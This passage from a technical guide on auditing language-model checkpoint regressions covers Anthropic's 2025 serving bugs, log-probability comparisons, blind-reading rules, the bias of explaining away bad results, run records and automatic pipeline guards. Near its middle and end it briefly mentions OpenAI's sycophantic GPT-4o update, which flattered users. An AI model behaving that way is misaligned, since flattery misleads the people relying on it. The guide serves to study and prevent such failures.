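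The first sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a context window of a million tokens. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to a wrong server. The routing was "sticky", so someone who reached a wrong server was likely to be sent back to it, while other users saw nothing unusual. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished extending the fix to other companies' cloud platforms on September 18.

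The second fault was a wrong setting on the TPU servers, introduced on August 25, that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third was in the code that chooses each token, and it began with an older problem. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. The 16-bit and 32-bit steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be left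 out of the choices. Anthropic added a workaround.

In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to deal with the mismatch in precision. They believed this had removed the cause, so they also removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second bug, which was in the compiler. To save time, the code found the most probable tokens with an approximate method that was supposed to be inexact only about the least likely candidates. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, so the best token could again be missing.

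This happened only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on, so a prompt could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, then switched to an exact method.

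Anthropic's benchmarks, spot checks and small trial releases missed all three faults. Anthropic says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token in the middle of a solution may not change the final answer. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and ruins every one of them lowers a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the standard error in the running example, so a benchmark could easily miss it. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with an ordinary traffic change.

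A benchmark can't detect a routing fault if its requests go directly to a correctly configured server. Anthropic therefore decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and it developed more sensitive tests to distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

### Comparing two deployments

To check whether two deployments of one checkpoint behave alike, a team can start with token probabilities. Comparing fresh responses is a crude test, because everything after the first different token will differ too. It is more informative to give both deployments the same stored response, as token IDs, and record the probability that each assigns to every token in it. The gap at position t is

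δₜ = log pₐ(t) − log p_b(t)

where pₐ and p_b are the two deployments' probabilities for that token. The team should first measure the gap between two runs of one deployment. Pape and colleagues found that most engines had a typical gap below 0.01 from the reference for the top token, and note that a gap of 0.1 means a change of about 10% in the probability.

The largest gaps in log-probability matter as well as the average. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* compares the software that generates text with the software used for training, both running the same Qwen3-8B weights. In a sentence that began "The problem states that", most tokens had almost the same probability in both programs, but at "that" the training software gave a higher probability to a colon and a line break. In a related training run, the average gap was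 small but the largest was close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of one in vLLM and zero in the training software. Gaps that begin with the first token suggest a difference in the input, such as an extra BOS token, whereas a few isolated gaps look more like rounding.

This comparison can miss faults in the code that picks the token. vLLM did not return probabilities after adjusting them for sampling, so Yao and colleagues had to modify it to get the ones it actually sampled from. The reported probabilities might therefore look normal even if a repetition penalty was applied or the top token was dropped. So the team should also generate responses to a fixed set of prompts on both deployments, score them, and apply the paired test above.

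Choosing the right prompts can make that test less work. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times with a little randomness on 12,032 questions and found that 5,604 always had the same result. Leaving these out removed nearly half the work and kept 89% of the questions whose scores changed when the researchers switched attention to 8 bits.

The team should send these prompts through the same route as users' requests, as well as to its test servers. It should spread them over many sessions and several times of day, because with sticky routing a single session may reach only good servers or only bad ones. When comparing two checkpoints, it should alternate requests between them so that both run under the same load. If one checkpoint does worse in production than on the test servers, users have a real problem, but going back to the old weights may not fix it.

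## Reaching a verdict and recording the comparison

After comparing the prompts, token IDs, scorer inputs, rating pages and serving software, the team has to decide whether the new checkpoint is worse. If the cause is still unclear, the pattern of the drop can suggest what to check next.

| What the auditor sees | Likely cause | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward falls, but the win rate against the old checkpoint does not | A change in the reward model's input shifted all its scores | Score both checkpoints' frozen outputs with the same inputs |
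| Scores fall to chance | The scorer reads the wrong position or can't find the answers | Read 20 responses next to the answers the scorer extracted |
| Failures cluster in long or multi-turn items | A length limit cuts text, or the template drops earlier turns or reasoning | Read the final prompts of the failed items and count how many reached a limit |
| Responses run on or stop early | The end marker, stop sequence or generation cap is wrong | Log why each response stopped, with its last token IDs |
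| Only the new checkpoint suffers | Its output has a new form that the pipeline can't handle, or the software loaded it with the wrong files | Run the crossed comparison and read the new checkpoint's failed responses |
| Human scores fall while automatic scores hold | The rating page, the instructions or the raters changed | Have the same raters judge both checkpoints on one page, with anchor items |
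| The drop starts on a software release date, not with the new checkpoint | The serving software or the product changed | Run the old checkpoint on the old and the new software |

Verma gives a similar table and warns that a match is only the start of an investigation. Most of these patterns can also come from a real regression. Suppose the new checkpoint earns 0.1 points more reward than the old one on 95 of 100 prompts and 10 points less on the other five. It wins 95% of comparisons, yet its average reward is about 0.4 points lower. If the average is still lower when both sets of responses get the same scorer inputs, the team should read the few worst responses.

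Human judgments can also be right when automatic scores hold steady. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

When a model and new software are released together, the date a problem began is weak evidence of which one caused it. Complaints about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team then tested every version of its command-line program from 0.40 onward and found no regression that the program's version could explain.

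### A rule for calling the regression real

The team should call a regression real if it meets three conditions:

- It remains when both checkpoints run through the same pipeline, after the team has checked that pipeline for faults.
- It is larger than the noise between runs of one checkpoint would explain.
- People can see it in the responses without knowing which checkpoint wrote them.

The last condition guards against scoring faults that remain even when both checkpoints go through the same pipeline. For example, someone reading the new checkpoint's answers will notice if correct ones were marked wrong because of odd formatting.

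For the reading, the team can draw about 40 questions at random from those whose outcome changed in either direction. Drawing only from the questions that the new checkpoint lost would almost guarantee that it looked worse. With the order shuffled and the checkpoint names hidden, the reader picks the better response in each pair and notes what is wrong with the other. If the responses were equally good, the old checkpoint would win 28 or more of the 40 pairs less than 1% of the time.

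If the drop meets the first two conditions but readers see no difference, the team should suspect the scorer first. But readers can miss real faults, such as a subtle bug in a program, so the team may need experts or further tests. If the drop is within the noise, the verdict is "undecided", because a small regression could still exist.

### When a fault becomes an excuse

Finding a fault makes it tempting to blame the whole drop on it. Take another pair of checkpoints, which scored 72% and 66% on 1,000 questions. The team finds that the new checkpoint's run had a lower generation cap, which cut off some of its answers. It raises the cap and reruns both checkpoints:

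| | Original runs | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 72% | 72% |
| New checkpoint | 66% | 70% |
| Difference | −6 points | −2 points |

Fixing the bug recovered four of the six points. The team should test the remaining two-point loss as if it were the original result, although many teams would stop after fixing a bug and recovering most of the loss.

Suppose 60 questions still change outcome between the checkpoints, 40 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, for a net drop of 2 points. The paired standard error is √[(0.06 − 0.02²)/1,000], or about 0.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −3.5 to −0.5 points. If blind readers also prefer the old checkpoint's answers, the regression is real, although the fault made it look three times as large.

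The same two-point drop would be inconclusive if results had changed on more questions. If 90 questions got worse and 70 got better, the interval would run from about −4.5 to +0.5. The team should then collect more answers, because these results are compatible with both no loss and a four-point loss.

A fault may also explain none of the drop. The Codex team compared the token IDs that reached the model across several months of API versions. It found two extra line breaks around the tool descriptions, but Tibo reports that further analysis showed no effect on performance. A team should therefore fix each fault separately and attribute to it only the points that the fix recovers.

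### How long to keep looking

Each extra check can uncover a real fault, but it also gives the team another opportunity to explain away a bad result. Suppose a drop is real, and each alternative setup the team tries has an independent 10% chance of making it disappear by luck. After ten tries, the chance that the drop has disappeared at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Particle physicists have the same problem. In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes experimenters who look for bugs when a result disagrees with accepted theory, probably find one, and keep fixing things until the agreement is acceptable, rather than until they believe they have dealt with every important bias. One sign of this is a set of published measurements that agree with each other and with theory far better than their stated errors should allow.

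Some physicists add a secret number to their result and remove it only after they have finished the analysis. A team comparing checkpoints can similarly have an outsider label them A and B, so the auditors decide on each repair without knowing which checkpoint it helps. This won't always work, because the form of the output may reveal which checkpoint is new.

A simpler protection is to write down the checks, the time allowed and the rules for rerunning before looking at more scores. In the Codex investigation, a small group spent Monday to Friday proposing causes and rejecting or fixing each one. They found several small problems, including a sampling bug that affected less than 0.25% of sessions, but no single large cause.

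In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026), the software never repeated a valid run, whatever its result. It repeated a crashed run once, and if the repeat also failed, the result counted as missing.

A team with a fixed list of checks can still correct a fault it discovers late, but it should have evidence that doesn't depend on the score, such as a log of cut-off responses, rather than a feeling that 64% must be too low. If the team finishes the list and the drop is still there, it should report a regression of unknown cause. It can keep looking for the cause, but it shouldn't treat the new checkpoint as cleared in the meantime.

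### Why good results need the same audit

*Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024) describes how computing researchers tend to accept a result that shows a change improved a system, but inspect every step when the system gets worse. This makes progress look greater than it is, because the team fixes the faults that lower its scores and leaves in those that raise them.

When both models ran in the same engine, the older Qwen3-8B processed 2.65 to 5.16 times as much text per second as Qwen3.5-9B on long prompts. Qwen3.5-9B had seemed faster in one of Verma's early comparisons, where the two models ran in different engines.

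Otterson nearly published a much more dramatic false result. In the study, one model wrote tests for a program, a tool planted small defects in the program, and a "critic" model wrote further tests to catch the defects that the first tests missed. Otterson compared critics from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first analysis, OpenAI's critic caught 217 defects that Anthropic's missed, and Anthropic's caught none that OpenAI's missed (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶).

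A cap of 16,000 output tokens had cut off responses from the wordier Anthropic model. The software rejected the model's unfinished tests, gave it no credit and recorded reasons that seemed unrelated to the cap. None of the automatic checks detected the fault. A skeptical reviewer found it after the analysis was complete by asking why those attempts had failed.

After the repair, the count was five to none (p = 0.0625). The rerun removed 32 of the 217 cases. The other 185 came from a program on which the repaired run never finished, so the rerun didn't refute them.

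In a larger experiment, OpenAI's critic then led Anthropic's by 66 defects. One run accounted for 39 of them, and in that run Anthropic's critic broke a formatting rule and then reached the new cap of 32,000 tokens. But 22 of the remaining 27 came from a single program on which the software had accepted most of the Anthropic critic's work. Otterson considers that pattern consistent with a difference in ability, so the cap should be treated as a possible cause of only part of the gap.

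### Repairing past results

After confirming a fault, the team should search its run records for every comparison in which either side used the faulty file, version or setting. A comparison with the fault on both sides may also be wrong, because the fault may have hurt one checkpoint more than the other.

Comparisons most urgently need rerunning when they still guide a decision, such as which dataset to train on, and their margin is smaller than the fault's likely effect. The team can rescore frozen outputs if the fault was in the scorer, but has to generate new responses if it was in the prompt, the tokenizer or the serving software. Some results may need no repair. When Verma found that a scorer could not parse one model's output format, the affected accuracy figures had to be discarded, but the energy measurements from the same study could be kept because they did not depend on the scorer.

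The team should rerun all the models affected by the fault, whatever their scores. Very low scores are often partly due to bad luck, so rerunning only those models would raise some of their scores by chance. In *About GSM8K Scores*, Weyaxi asked why some math scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard were rising. A maintainer replied that a bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low, and that the staff were rerunning the test on those models. Rerunning a few models that the bug supposedly missed would also help check that the list of affected models is complete.

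Adding a constant to the old scores is rarely enough to correct for a fault. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, a better answer checker moved many models up the leaderboard by 200 places or more. If the old checker had lowered every score equally, the order would not have changed.

Charts should not connect scores from different pipelines with a line. In the running example, the team can draw one line from 70% to 71% for the two checkpoints in the old pipeline and another from 65% to 64% for the new one. A line from 70% to 64% would show a six-point decline that neither pipeline measured. If the team has only one score from each pipeline, it should leave the points unconnected and label each with its pipeline version. It should also keep the original figures in a separate log, marked as superseded, with the reason, so that a reader who finds an old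 number can learn why it was replaced.

### What the run record should contain

Run records have no settled format. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request by the US standards agency for comments on draft guidance, notes that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The fields below mainly follow Verma, with a last row for human ratings.

| Part of the record | Fields |
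|---|---|
| Identity | Run ID and time; version of the evaluation code; exact revisions of the weights and tokenizer; hashes of the chat template and prompt template |
| Test data | Dataset revision and split; question IDs and their order; few-shot examples; any preprocessing; hashes of the rendered prompts |
| Software and hardware | Inference engine and version; fingerprint of the software environment; framework and driver versions; type and number of chips; how the model was split among them |
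| Execution | Numerical precision; compression of the weights; attention program; caching; batch and scheduling settings |
| Generation | Temperature and other sampling settings; random seed; reasoning setting; generation cap; stop rules |
| Scoring | Versions of the extraction rule and scorer; metric; excluded items; method of averaging; uncertainty; for a judge, its revision, prompt, sampling settings and the order of responses |
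| Results | Raw responses; extracted answer, score and failure reason for each question; response lengths; truncation rate; engine logs; hashes of all these files |
| Human ratings | Saved rating pages; instructions; rater IDs; dates; order of responses; anchor items |

The record should identify each exact revision by its fixed ID, because a label such as "main" or "latest" may point to different files next week. The software should create the record when the run starts and add the results at the end, because a record reconstructed from memory may omit the setting that changed the score.

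The record should also state whether the team meant to give both checkpoints the same prompt or each its own template, because a later reader can't always tell.

Even with a complete record, the team may not be able to reproduce the same text, because that can also require the same request order and timing, batch contents and cache state. For most audits, a record that lets the team repeat the conditions is enough.

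Agents need more fields, because their software decides what the model sees and when it stops. Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure card with seven parts:

| Part of the agent software | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Execution | Isolation from other systems; access to files and the network; time limits; maximum number of steps |
| Tools | The tools and their descriptions; the form of error messages; which errors lead to a retry |
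| Context | Length limit; order of material; rules for summarizing, retrieval, memory and caching |
| Scheduling | The agent's main loop; rules for stopping, retrying, delegating and undoing steps |
| Observability | Logs and saved states; whether an auditor can trace a failure afterward |
| Verification | Output parser; format checks; self-checks; final tests |
| Governance | Permissions; protection of passwords and keys; points that need human approval |

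Their experiment supports this level of detail. They ran three leading models in three versions of an agent scaffold on 100 coding tasks, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's average score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The models' order also changed between scaffolds, but with 100 tasks the smaller gaps between models could easily be due to chance.

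### Automatic guards

Software can enforce much of this. Verma recommends rejecting a run automatically if its record lacks a required field or a scorer version, uses a label that can change, or contains a hash that matches no stored file. The same program can compare the template and tokenizer hashes with those of the previous run and, if they differ, stop until someone records a reason. It should also compare the token IDs the engine receives for a few fixed prompts, since an engine can add a token even when every file is unchanged.

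Another safeguard is to check that the run did what it was supposed to do. Verma describes servers that answered a status request but could not generate text, and programs that reported success without producing results. Generating a short text at the start of the run and checking for the expected results at the end would catch both problems.

After the false result, Otterson changed the software so that the request and the truncation check use the same cap. A response that reaches the cap now causes a visible error, and the software keeps the unfinished text. This caught three more truncated responses in the second experiment, but the check covers only Anthropic's model because the software sets no cap for OpenAI's. If OpenAI's servers cut off a response, the truncation could still go unnoticed.

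The team should include a fixed reference checkpoint in every evaluation. If its score moves by more than the usual noise, the pipeline has probably changed. In the earlier example with 40 changed answers in 1,000, the standard error of the difference between two identical runs was about 0.6 points. An alarm set at 1.2 points would go off by chance about once in 17 runs, and one set at 1.9 points about once in 370. The reference should produce the same kind of output as the checkpoints under test, because a reference that never reasons before it answers won't reveal a fault that affects only reasoning. Teams that work on several kinds of model may need more than one reference.

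For each fault it repairs, the team should also add a test that fails if the fault returns. The team should run these tests before it removes a workaround, because removing a workaround exposed a deeper bug in Anthropic's serving software.

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of users first, then to more. Some users should stay on the old version throughout, so that changes in traffic affect both groups. A rare fault may not appear in a small trial group. Anthropic now plans waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. Releasing new weights and new software on different days makes a later drop in quality easier to trace.

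Reducing the number of setups in use also helps. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its staff to the setup that customers had and removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off). A team comparing checkpoints should also keep the previous weights and software ready to run. Even with an earlier version available, OpenAI took about 24 hours to fully withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update.
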